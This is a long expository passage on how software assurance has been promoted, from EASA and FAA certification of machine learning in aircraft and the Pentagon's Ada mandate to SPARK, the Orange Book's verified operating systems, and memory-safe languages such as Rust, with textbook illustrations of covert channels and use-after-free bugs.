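Aircraft makers now want machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering struggles with, such as recognising what lies ahead in poor visibility, so keeping to verifiable software may mean giving up real capability. But DO-178 assumes that people write requirements and then write code that others can trace back to them, whereas a neural network gets its behaviour from data. Structural coverage also reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

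The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by keeping machine learning out of the most critical software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components at level A or B. At lower levels, it will initially accept only those that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. It also wants makers to put a numerical bound on how well a network's performance carries over to new data. Such a bound may be useful, but it is much weaker than a proof covering every input.

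The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says on its *Technical Discipline* page that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". It prefers to learn from individual applications. In an early case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes. The FAA and Collins agreed on acceptable evidence, based on the network's design, training data and test results. They deliberately chose a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

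American and European engineers are also writing a joint standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises the draft, which excludes systems that keep learning in service and any use above level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report that month (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed the standard as under development.

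EASA's rules are unfinished too. The agency made its first formal proposal in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Draft guidance from June 2026 extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

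Public money is again paying for some of the methods. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded MLEAP, a two-year project in which, EASA says, an Airbus subsidiary, a French national laboratory and the company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet the new requirements. Unlike the earlier French projects, which made already restricted programs easier to prove, MLEAP had to find evidence for programs that nobody designed to be provable. In the meantime, regulators can keep networks out of level A, however capable the networks become. EASA acknowledges that some uses of AI bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not, so keeping networks out may lead to some deaths as well as prevent others.

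## The US military's Ada mandate

RATP imposed the B method on one supplier for one metro line, and Airbus adopted proof voluntarily. The US Department of Defense intervened on a much larger scale. It commissioned Ada, a programming language whose rules let a machine catch many programming mistakes, and then ordered its contractors to use it. Ada became the most common language in weapons software but never spread far beyond it.

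### One language in place of hundreds

The Defense Department's computer systems cost 51% more in 1973 than in 1968, even though hardware was getting much cheaper, so software seemed the likely cause. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the department requested, cites an estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects in use, though nobody ever counted them thoroughly. GAO's *Programming Language* (1989), by Congress's auditors, puts the number at over 300. Some languages were used by only one project or contractor, and few had enough users to justify building good tools. Programmers could not easily move between projects, and often only the company that had written a system could maintain it.

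In 1975 the department began to define a single language for embedded computers, which are built into larger systems such as missiles. No existing language met its requirements, so in 1977 it paid four companies to produce competing designs. A team led by Jean Ichbiah at Cii-Honeywell Bull, a French computer maker, won in 1979. The department mainly wanted to save money, but also to make software more reliable.

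### What Ada checks

In Ada, a programmer can state the limits on a value and have the computer enforce them. Suppose a missile launcher has eight tubes, and its program keeps a record of whether each one is loaded. The programmer can declare:

type Tube is range 1 .. 8;

The program chooses the next tube by adding 1 to the current one, and the programmer has forgotten that tube 8 is the last. When the Ada program reaches 9, it detects that the number is out of range before storing it and jumps to error-handling code, which might cancel the launch. In C, the tube number would normally be an ordinary integer, which can hold a 9. If the program then marked tube 9 as empty, it would overwrite whatever lay next to the eight records in memory. The damage might appear much later, in an unrelated part of the program.

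Ada catches other mistakes before the program runs. If a programmer declares feet and metres as separate types, the compiler rejects any attempt to add one to the other, whereas a C compiler would add the two numbers. The National Research Council also found that Ada had better checks on pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, and stronger barriers between the parts of a program.

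This is much weaker than formal verification, which could prove in advance that the program will never try to select the ninth tube. The range check detects the error only when the program makes the attempt, possibly in combat. But as long as nobody switches the checks off, the buyer knows that certain kinds of mistake will be detected, whoever wrote the code.

The checks made compilers larger and harder to build, and early Ada programs were often too big or too slow. The computers in one Army helicopter project had to respond in less than four milliseconds. GAO reported that engineers recommended assembly language, which corresponds directly to the machine's instructions, for small time-critical parts of such systems. Of the 100 Ada projects GAO examined, 69 also used another language, and 44 of those used assembly. Engineers at the Software Engineering Institute, which the department funded,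 blamed immature compilers for the slow code but agreed that Ada itself might need changing to control the timing of tasks.

### From a memo to a law

The mandate began with a memo in June 1983. The accompanying draft directive, the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983), required Ada in mission-critical programmes that entered advanced development from January 1984 or full-scale engineering from July 1984. Rowley's *Ada Compiler Status and Assoc'd DoD Policy* (1983), a post on an early internet forum, reported that the first "production-quality" Ada compiler, which worked on two manufacturers' equipment, had also passed its official tests in June 1983. Contractors had between six months and a year to prepare for a language that most of their computers could not yet run well.

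Under the 1983 directive, projects could get a waiver to use one of several older approved languages, and most new systems did not use Ada. The Department of Defense never made that directive final. In March 1987 it issued a stricter one, *Use of Ada in Weapon Systems* (1987), which applied immediately to new weapons and to any upgrade that redesigned or added more than a third of the software. Three days later, the department's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987) extended the requirement to all other software, unless another approved language would cost less over the system's life. The approved list included Fortran, Cobol and Pascal, but not C. Waiver requests had to include an analysis of risks and lifetime costs. Commercial software that the department did not modify or maintain needed no waiver.

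Congress thought this was still too slow and put the mandate into law. GAO's *Programming Language* (1991) quotes the provision, which required all the department's software to be written in Ada from June 1991 "where cost effective", unless an official granted an exemption. The Navy, which had let its information systems use any approved language, then changed its policy. The services still disagreed about when a project needed a waiver.

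By 1988 the department had provided about $201 million to three organisations that promoted Ada and better software methods. It had also committed about $190 million to studies, demonstrations and tools, though the two sums may overlap. Some of this money went into compilers and tools that the services tried to build themselves. The Army spent about $33 million on a set of more than 70 tools before ending the project and giving the results away. The Air Force set out to build a complete programming environment but settled for a compiler after delays and rising costs.

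GAO could not find any project designed to measure whether Ada saved money in the long run. In December 1987, nine months after the stricter directive, the Under Secretary of the Army said publicly that he had yet to see convincing evidence of long-run savings from Ada.

### A rule that many projects ignored

By the mid-1990s the department had nearly 50 million lines of Ada in weapons and command systems. Of the mission-critical code written in standard high-level languages, 33% was in Ada, 37% in other approved languages and 22% in C. C had become the second most common language in this code, though it was never on the approved list. About a fifth of all mission-critical software was not written in standard high-level languages, so Ada's share of the total was about 26%. The number of languages had fallen, as the department had hoped, but the National Research Council could not tell how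 much of the drop was due to the mandate.

A project that used C was supposed to have a waiver. The services had granted only 31 since 1992, and they approved most of the requests they received, so the council concluded that most projects avoiding Ada had never requested one. Many managers feared that a request would reflect badly on them. Some of them ignored the rule, and others used Ada where it made little sense. Projects repeatedly passed over good tools for building graphical interfaces only because the tools were not written in Ada or did not produce Ada code.

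The department also lacked people who could judge requests for exceptions. The council thought the officials in charge could handle the few they received, but lacked the expertise to assess all those they would have received if every project had followed the rules. RATP had its own engineers, who could examine a supplier's proof and reject it, whereas the Pentagon applied its rule to far more projects, often through staff who knew too little about software to judge whether an exception was justified. Ralph Crafts, who sold Ada tools, told the journalist John Keller in 1997 that dropping the mandate would change nothing because "we haven't had an enforced mandate".

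### Whether Ada improved the software

The best-known comparisons favour Ada. The National Research Council collected these figures for defects per thousand lines of code:

| Type of software | Ada | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | no figure |
| Weapons with embedded computers | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Military information systems | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

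Comparing languages by lines of code can mislead, because one language may need more lines to do the same job. The first row comes from a 1995 study by Zeigler, who corrected for this. In a project with more than a million lines in each language, a feature took an average of 109 lines in Ada and 94 in C. Per feature, the C code therefore had (0.68 × 94) ÷ (0.10 × 109), or about 5.9, times as many defects, and it cost about 1.37 times as much. Zeigler checked whether the C programmers were less able or had harder tasks, and found no sign of either. But the study covered one experienced team, and Zeigler thought that design, testing and skill all mattered more than language.

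Other results were less favourable for Ada. In telecommunications software, C++ had slightly fewer defects than Ada for the same amount of functionality. NASA found that its Ada projects were cheaper than its Fortran projects because engineers reused more code. When they began reusing code in the same way in Fortran, they made similar savings, though Ada's defect rate remained less than half of Fortran's. On the Boeing 777, where about 70% of the new code was in Ada, Boeing found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

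The council warned that the data were too weak to settle the matter. Most of the data were in private databases, organisations counted lines and defects differently, and perhaps only the successful projects had reported. The council's conclusion that Ada was better for weapons software rested partly on anecdotes and expert judgement, and its committee included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products. Ada probably did reduce defects, since several independent comparisons found that it did and the checks offer a plausible explanation. It remains unclear how much Ada reduced defects and whether it saved money. The department had required Ada for more than a decade without collecting the data that could have answered either question.

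### Why Ada stayed in defence

Ada largely failed outside defence. It accounted for an estimated 2% of applications in the United States, and fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it. The National Research Council identified several causes, not all of which operated at the same time.

Ada's first problem was its tools. Good compilers did not appear until several years after the language's debut in 1980, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. Many technical organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. These organisations were unwilling to reconsider when Ada and its compilers improved. C compilers were easier to build and sold in larger numbers, so they were usually the first to appear for each new microprocessor, while Ada compilers were often the last.

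Universities then had little reason to teach Ada. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 institutions with computer science courses found 285 that offered any Ada, and only six of the 53 leading American departments did. Programmers had little reason to learn it either. In job advertisements the committee reviewed in two newspapers, Ada made up fewer than 3% of the mentions of languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23%. Defence work was also shrinking, so an engineer who knew only Ada risked struggling to find work. The lack of courses and jobs resulted partly from Ada's slow start and also prolonged it, much as Arthur's model of lock-in would predict.

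In the 1990s commercial software became a bigger obstacle to using Ada, even within the department. Systems increasingly relied on databases, networks and graphical interfaces that companies sold ready-made. These companies provided a way to connect their products to programs in C, but the Ada version often came months or years later and cost more. The military had been a dominant buyer of software when it commissioned Ada. The commercial market had since grown so much that the military was only one large customer, and it could no longer get better Ada support by insisting on it.

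The slow start may have been avoidable. The department aimed its subsidies at its own contractors, who were already under orders to use Ada. People elsewhere found compilers and training hard to get, and for a time export controls also restricted the technology. A free, good-quality Ada compiler came out in the 1990s with support from the department's Ada office. If it had come out ten years earlier, it might have won over some of the universities and companies that were still choosing a language. But it would not have stopped the commercial market from outgrowing the military one, so Ada would probably still have lost most ordinary business software.

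### The end of the mandate

The National Research Council advised the department to keep the mandate only for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and battle management, and to spend about $15 million a year supporting Ada. Over half the money would have gone to new tools, and $1.5 million to university courses. The council calculated that savings on maintaining existing code alone would justify the expense. It did not believe that the commercial market, worth about $200 million a year, could keep Ada's tools in good condition without help. If the department would not fund this support, the council advised it to drop the requirement altogether.

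The department dropped the requirement. In a memo titled *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997), the assistant secretary responsible for computing, told the services to consider Ada alongside other languages and said that waiver requests were "no longer required". According to Keller, Paige believed engineers would accept Ada more readily if nobody forced it on them.

Ada also lost funding. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* reported in 1998 that the office, which cost about $4 million a year, would close that September. The office had supported Ada training for more than 7,000 military personnel. A senior Pentagon official assured Congress that Ada was "a commercial success" with a strong community that did not depend on government projects, nearly the opposite of the council's conclusion.

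Ada survived the end of the mandate. Keller (2000), in *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world*, reported that several suppliers were optimistic. Green Hills said that its Ada business was growing by 40 to 50% a year, with work on aircraft such as the B-1B and B-52 bombers, and some suppliers thought that ending the mandate had removed a source of resentment. These companies had an interest in sounding optimistic, and Green Hills admitted that part of its growth came from competitors giving up.

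The military's continued use of Ada is weak evidence that it preferred the language, because it owned tens of millions of lines of Ada code that could not be translated quickly or cheaply. Boeing's selection of Ada for its airliners in 1985 is better evidence that the language had some appeal of its own, because no mandate applied to them. Like the military, Boeing wanted to replace a jumble of languages. But it could choose Ada only because the Pentagon had paid to create it.

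### SPARK, the provable subset

Ada's checks also gave researchers a good starting point for proof. In the 1980s, a group at the University of Southampton in England began work on SPARK, a version of Ada without the features that make programs hard to analyse. A SPARK tool can prove, before a program runs, that none of its run-time checks will fail.

The launcher program shows the difference. Suppose that the programmer corrects it, so that it returns to tube 1 after tube 8 and otherwise adds 1 to the current tube, c. For the second case, the tool has to prove:

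if 1 ≤ c ≤ 8 and c ≠ 8, then 1 ≤ c + 1 ≤ 8.

This is true, because c is at most 7. For the original program, the tool would have failed to prove the same conclusion without the condition c ≠ 8, since c could be 8. The programmer would have learned of the mistake before it caused an emergency in the field. Once the proof succeeds, engineers can also remove the run-time check, which makes the program slightly faster.

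Programmers can go further and prove that each part of the program meets a contract, as Airbus does for its C code. They can also stop at something easier to prove, such as that the program never reads or writes outside its arrays. In the early 1990s the Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK for its most critical software. At first it used only SPARK's restricted language and an analysis of how information flowed through the program, because the provers and computers of the time were too weak for much more.

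SPARK's restrictions were severe for ordinary programming. The language had no pointers until 2019. Its designers then added them under a rule, popularised by the language Rust, that only one part of a program may control a piece of data at a time. Some common structures, such as lists with links in both directions, still break this rule. That matters less in small control programs, which often avoid such structures anyway.

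SPARK's most prominent recent user is NVIDIA. RISC-V International, which oversees an open processor design, posted an earlier announcement that NVIDIA would rewrite selected security-critical firmware, the low-level software that controls its chips, from C into Ada and SPARK. In June 2025 AdaCore, the main supplier of SPARK tools, announced that NVIDIA had used the languages for some of the most critical parts of DRIVE OS, its operating system for self-driving vehicles. The two companies published their development process for others to copy. AdaCore reported a larger team and closer partnerships as it entered 2026, but few companies prove their software this way.

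NVIDIA's decision is better evidence of SPARK's value than the old weapons code, because the company was moving from C and no government had told it to change. It did have to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, and it expected the new languages to make the required verification more efficient. Like Airbus, it adopted proof where a standard already required expensive evidence.

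## The Orange Book and the market for verified operating systems

In 1983, the US Department of Defense published graded security standards for operating systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. To reach the highest class, a manufacturer had to prove mathematically that its system's design was secure. The department paid for research and offered to evaluate products free of charge, but it did not order anyone to build such a system. It expected customer demand to lead manufacturers to aim for higher classes over time. Very few systems reached the highest class, and those that did sold very poorly.

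### From break-ins to proof

In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, through terminals that could be in different buildings. This made secrets harder to protect. The Air Force's airlift command ran mostly unclassified flights but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews, so it wanted to keep secrets on a computer that people without clearance also used. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that an expert panel told the Air Force in 1972 that no existing system could do this safely. The panel put the cost of the resulting inefficiency at $100 million a year.

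Teams that tried to break into existing systems always seemed to succeed, even after expensive repairs. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the panel, wanted a security kernel instead, a program in the core of the operating system that checks every attempt to reach data. The kernel must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to analyse completely. The rest of the operating system can then contain mistakes, or even hostile code, without leaking a secret. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

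The panel had assumed that the government would pay for the research and then order secure systems to its own specifications. But Air Force headquarters never fully supported the work, and the money ran out in 1976. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes how Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the plan in the late 1970s so that manufacturers would build security into their ordinary products and a government centre would grade them. Manufacturers disliked this less than building to government specifications, but it made the programme depend on what their other customers wanted.

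### Two rules and their gaps

Proving that a system is secure requires a definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research corporation MITRE, developed the standard one in the 1970s. In a simplified version, every file and running program has a level, from 0 for unclassified to 3 for top secret. A program may read only files at or below its own level ("no read up") and write only to files at or above it ("no write down").

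The ban on reading up copies the way offices treat paper documents. The ban on writing down guards against a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function. Suppose a colonel opens a secret file in a text editor that an enemy has altered to copy everything into an unclassified file. The editor runs at level 2, so it can read the secret file, but the kernel stops it from writing to a file at level 0. In general, if a program at level s reads a file at level a and writes to one at level b, then

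a ≤ s ≤ b,

so no program can use files to move information downward. Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts in a secure state, and obeys the rules at every step, stays secure. The invariants in the B method work in the same way.

Practical systems needed exceptions to the ban on writing down. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for printing, handles documents at every level. It must run at level 3 to read the top-secret ones, but the ban then stops it from putting an unclassified document in the queue for an unclassified printer. Designers therefore made the spooler a "trusted subject", exempt from the ban, and had to show separately that it never mixed documents of different levels. Backup programs and network software needed exemptions too, and each exemption meant more code to verify.

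The rules also missed covert channels, through which a program could send information without writing to a file. Most systems refuse to let one program change a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse running at top secret can exploit this with an unclassified file, which it is allowed to read. It holds the file open to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. An unclassified program keeps trying to write to the file, and each refusal or success reveals a digit. At ten digits a second, a 128-digit encryption key would leak in about 13 seconds without either program breaking a rule. Closing every such channel often slowed the system badly for legitimate users, so designers settled for reducing the channels' speed.

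In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described what looked like a more basic gap. McLean imagined a system that responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking a rule, and McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held for the system. Experts disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but the example shows that security under the model depended heavily on when a label may change, which the two rules did not specify.

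### The classes

In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, who was chief scientist of the National Security Agency's evaluation centre at the time, recalls a dispute over how to grade products. Some experts wanted each manufacturer to choose the security requirements that its product would be judged against. Schell argued that purchasing officers could not compare the resulting combinations of requirements and needed a single scale of ratings, and the group writing the criteria agreed.

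The lowest class, D, was for products that failed to qualify for any other. The table gives the main addition at each higher class and the number of evaluations that manufacturers completed. These numbers are sums of Lipner's yearly figures. Some products are counted more than once because the centre evaluated several versions.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and control access to their files | 1 |
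| C2 | Records that trace actions to individual users | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and compulsory rules based on them | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A simpler, better-isolated kernel, with a convincing argument that its design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected manufacturers to move quickly through it to B2 and above, but only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in those classes.

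Drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, which required proof of the program itself as well as its design, but the final version omitted it because the technology was not ready. On one project that did prove its code, highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines a day. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have taken one person between seven and twenty years. The code of a complete kernel was not proved until seL4, decades later.

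Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called relying on design proofs a "travesty of mathematical proof", because the finished program might not match the design. Peter Neumann, a researcher at SRI International, thought that proving code was pointless if the design was wrong, and that manufacturers changed their systems too quickly for anyone to prove every part.

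### The early kernels

Neumann's own project had shown how hard the work was. SRI began designing the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. Seven years later it had a 400-page specification and some proofs, and the project's report suggested the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify the code of a kernel for the Unix operating system and stopped after 35 to 40%.

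Autodin II, a planned military network, was the most important attempt of the 1970s to use these methods in a working system. The Pentagon chose a design with a verified kernel in 1976, but its request for bids had not properly defined "kernel" or the proof it required. The parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". The system gained its security certification two and a half years late, and in 1982 the Pentagon cancelled it in favour of a more conventional network protected by encryption.

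In 1985 Honeywell's SCOMP, a small computer with a kernel of about 10,000 lines, became the first system to achieve an A1 rating. The verification tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so engineers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell aimed for B3 and did no more formal work.

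### Digital's VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation had a better chance of reaching ordinary customers, because its VAX computers were already popular. Paul Karger and Steven Lipner, who later wrote a history of the Orange Book, had the idea for a VAX security kernel in 1981. The kernel would make one computer behave like several, each with its own security level and its own copy of a standard Digital operating system, so customers could keep their existing software.

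The VAX security kernel worked well enough to be used for its own development. Karger, Zurko and colleagues report in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that about 40 engineers and managers used it for this on a typical day. With only limited tuning, it delivered between 30% and 90% of the capacity of VMS, Digital's main operating system, depending on the work. An earlier kernel for IBM machines had delivered 10% to 50% of the capacity of a system that was already slower than an ordinary one.

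The kernel had grown to 48,785 executable statements, compared with 1,000 instructions in the early demonstration. Engineers expected the formal specification to take another 12,400 lines. Writing it exposed several bugs, and Karger and colleagues thought that the discipline A1 required had definitely improved the software. But although the first prototype ran VMS in 1984, full testing with outside users did not begin until late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were old and expensive for their speed, and to save time the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network.

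Digital cancelled the product in 1990, and Lipner was the manager responsible. Some of the team believed there were enough buyers, but Lipner thought Digital would never recover the cost of updating the kernel, because it was a system for shared computers "in a world that had largely moved to work stations".

### What proof cost on LOCK

The best figures for the cost of proof come from LOCK, a system that the evaluation centre commissioned from Honeywell in 1987. A spin-off, Secure Computing, later took it over. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) reports the figures. Smith worked for Secure Computing, but the labour records came from a government contract with regular audits. The project had cost about $23 million by 1992. Formal specification and proof added 58% to the labour on the security-critical software. Together with extra checks on the encryption,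 they added 26% to total development labour.

LOCK ran at about 97% of the speed of a comparable Unix computer, though it had a second processor to make the security decisions. A verified design therefore did not have to lose as much speed as the VAX did.

Formal work found 68% of the flaws in LOCK's multilevel security, including design errors that would have been expensive to correct later. This supports Neumann's view that design proofs were worth having. Testing found only 11%, but the team did relatively little of it. When the company tested LOCK's successor much more thoroughly, it found many further flaws in the same mechanisms.

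That successor was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between secret and unclassified networks. Formal methods could have detected only 14% of the flaws found in it. The guard also had to move data downward, which the Bell–LaPadula rules forbid, because users on the secret network could send out messages after checking that they contained nothing secret. The proof showed that the system enforced the rules except where privileged software bypassed them, and the guard's own software was privileged. Smith concedes that this made the original analysis irrelevant. Later releases specified what the guard should do, and proofs about that specification were useful.

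LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation, because Secure Computing was a new company and could not risk the cost. The company gave its specifications and proofs directly to military customers, who used them, along with independent tests, to approve the mail guard.

### Why so few people bought verified systems

The Pentagon's delays did a lot of damage. Evaluators often had to decide what the Orange Book meant for a particular product, and Schaefer says each decision took weeks, months or even years. The decisions also tended to add requirements, which was known as "criteria creep". Manufacturers hired staff to write design documents that only the evaluators would use. By the time a product received its rating, the version on sale was often several releases ahead, and some companies gave up because their hardware had become obsolete.

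Even companies that had helped with the drafts could not predict how their products would be rated. An early draft gave IBM's RACF security software as an example of C2, but RACF went on to receive the only C1 rating ever awarded. Lipner remembers that IBM had refused to guarantee that new files contained no data from deleted ones, because it wanted to preserve speed. Schaefer attributes the rating to customers who wanted to be able to switch off the audit records. In both accounts, IBM had put performance ahead of a higher rating.

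Export controls also reduced sales. Karger and colleagues warned that the controls on A1 systems could make it hard to recover the cost of earning the rating, and Digital expected trouble selling even to close NATO allies. But the controls cannot explain why American agencies bought so little.

Low demand was probably the main cause, since SCOMP had its rating by 1985 and still hardly sold. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about secrecy, and they had no clearances for the labels to enforce. Military users did not always like the rules either. On ADEPT-50, a system from the Vietnam War with similar restrictions, users found that nobody else could open files they had just created. In a later Navy experiment with email, a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable.

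Government buyers were also inconsistent. Some asked for strong security and then waived the requirement, similar to how many projects ignored the Ada rule. One purchasing officer would not let the Air Force require B2, because only Honeywell's Multics qualified and the requirement would have shut out competitors. Others demanded A1 for work that needed only B1, and at least one asked for A2, a rating that did not exist. Schaefer could not persuade the evaluation centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any of the commercial products the centre had approved.

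These problems made each other worse. Proof and evaluation made secure systems late and expensive, so buyers chose newer, cheaper ones, and low sales pushed the price up further. RATP avoided this in Paris by paying for the B method's tools and then buying the software that Matra built with them. The Pentagon paid for research and evaluation but left manufacturers to pay for most commercial products, with no promise that anyone would buy them. A guaranteed order might have sustained one or two A1 systems. But it would not have made the rules less burdensome, and the government was too small a part of the market to change how manufacturers built everything else.

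### The retreat to C2

By the late 1980s the evaluation centre had lowered its aim. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 was much easier to achieve than the higher classes because it required no labels and no proof. Manufacturers completed 20 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1990 and another 56 over the next eight years. Most large companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies that bought one complied almost automatically.

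C2's main features, such as file permissions and audit records, are now common in ordinary operating systems. Lipner thinks the Orange Book may deserve some of the credit but leaves open whether manufacturers would have added these features anyway. A good comparison group would be hard to find, because nearly all the big American manufacturers sold to the government.

The ratings meant less than buyers might have hoped. In 1996 the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. When independent researchers began publishing security holes in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better under attack than others.

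By then other countries had their own schemes, and manufacturers had to go through more than one evaluation. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book around the end of the decade. It largely followed the European practice of grading a product's features separately from the evidence that they worked, so a simple device could earn a high grade for evidence without the elaborate features of an A1 system. Schaefer considers the Common Criteria confusing and still prefers the Orange Book's single scale. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

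Lipner reasonably judges the attempt to create a rich supply of highly secure systems a failure. Companies started no new general-purpose systems for B2 or above after about 1990. Such systems survived in a niche in defence and network security. An updated SCOMP was still on sale in 2014, military sites adopted the Standard Mail Guard, and Secure Computing reused LOCK's architecture in Sidewinder, a commercial firewall.

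## Memory-safe languages

The Orange Book called for manufacturers to prove that a whole operating system kept secrets. A memory-safe language guarantees only that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. This property is the same for every program, so nobody has to write a specification, and the compiler does most of the checking. The guarantee is valuable because attackers rely heavily on memory errors. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) notes that about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve such errors.

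Memory-safe languages were common by the late 1990s, but operating systems, browsers and firmware were still written in C and C++, mainly for speed and control. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, offers memory safety at about the speed of C. It has spread much further into ordinary software than Ada, even though the Pentagon ordered companies to use Ada and nobody ordered them to use Rust.

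### A bug that Rust rejects

In a hypothetical chat server, each online user has a record that shows whether they are an administrator. When Alice logs in, the program reserves a block of memory at address 5000 for her record, and the code that handles file deletions saves a copy of the address. When she logs out, the program frees the block for reuse, but the deletion code keeps the saved address. An attacker then sends a message of the same size, which the program happens to store at 5000. The next time the deletion code checks Alice's permissions, it reads the attacker's message instead of her record, and the attacker has chosen the bytes so that they mean "administrator".

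This is a use-after-free bug. A C compiler usually accepts it, and tests can easily miss it because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while.

In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the data automatically when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the data through a reference, but no reference may outlast the data. In the program below, the first line creates a piece of text, the second borrows it, the third frees it and the fourth tries to print it through the reference.

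```
let record = String::from("Alice: ordinary user");
let saved = &record;
drop(record);
println!("{}", saved);
```

The compiler rejects the third line, because the fourth still needs the text. If the programmer deletes the fourth line, the program compiles.

Under a second rule, data can have any number of references that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but not both at once. Without this rule, one part of a program could add an item to a list while another part was reading it. If the list no longer fitted in its block of memory, the program would copy it to a larger block and free the original, and the part still reading it would be left with the address of freed memory.

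The compiler can't always tell whether a position in an array will be in range, so the program checks this while running, as Ada programs do, and normally stops if the check fails. Stopping is safer than corrupting memory, but it can still do damage. Wallach attributes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to a Rust program that stopped because a value its programmer had counted on was missing.

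The rules also exclude some correct programs. Lists with links in both directions, for example, are awkward to write, as they are in SPARK. Programmers can mark a block "unsafe" and take responsibility for it in cases like these, or when they need to interact with hardware or C code.

### Why garbage collection was not enough

Java, JavaScript and Go prevent use-after-free bugs in a different way. Instead of the programmer freeing memory, a garbage collector periodically works out which blocks the program can still reach and frees the rest. Alice's record therefore stays in memory as long as any code still holds its address.

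The garbage collector uses processor time and extra memory, and it may pause the program unpredictably. Suppose a phone has to send sound to its speaker every 5 milliseconds, and the collector pauses the program for 20 milliseconds once a minute. The pauses take up only 0.03% of the running time, but the listener hears a gap every minute. Modern collectors usually pause for much less time, but they use more memory or processor time to do so. An operating system kernel also needs exact control over where its data sits in memory.

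Garbage-collected languages were therefore less capable in the software where memory errors did the most damage. Android uses a lot of Java and Kotlin, but its engineers treat them as complements to C and C++, not replacements. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a garbage collector, and the predictable timing that results, among Rust's main attractions for systems code. Rust also works directly with existing C code, so a team can switch one component at a time.

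### Who paid for Rust

Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, began Rust as a personal project in 2006. Mozilla started funding it in 2009 and used it to build an experimental browser engine, parts of which later went into its Firefox browser. In 2020 Mozilla laid off about a quarter of its staff, including many people who worked on Rust or the engine. Amazon Web Services, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla set up the Rust Foundation in February 2021 to support the language.

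Mozilla's funding of Rust was steering at first, in the sense that it paid for a language with almost no users, few tools and an uncertain future. As in Arthur's model, a small amount of money could still make a large difference at that stage. But Mozilla wanted to use Rust itself, and it had no power over anyone else. The companies that took over the support could all have stayed with C++. Microsoft, for example, chose to rewrite SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, in Rust. Adoption continued after Mozilla cut back its support, which suggests that by 2020 Rust was spreading on merit.

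Rust also avoided some of the problems that had held Ada back. Its compiler was free from the start, and it relied on LLVM, a set of components that C and C++ compilers already used, so Rust's designers did not have to write a new code generator for every processor. Government support came late. When DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, announced its programme to translate C into Rust, it cited an existing "cultural shift" toward the language as one reason.

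### The evidence from Android

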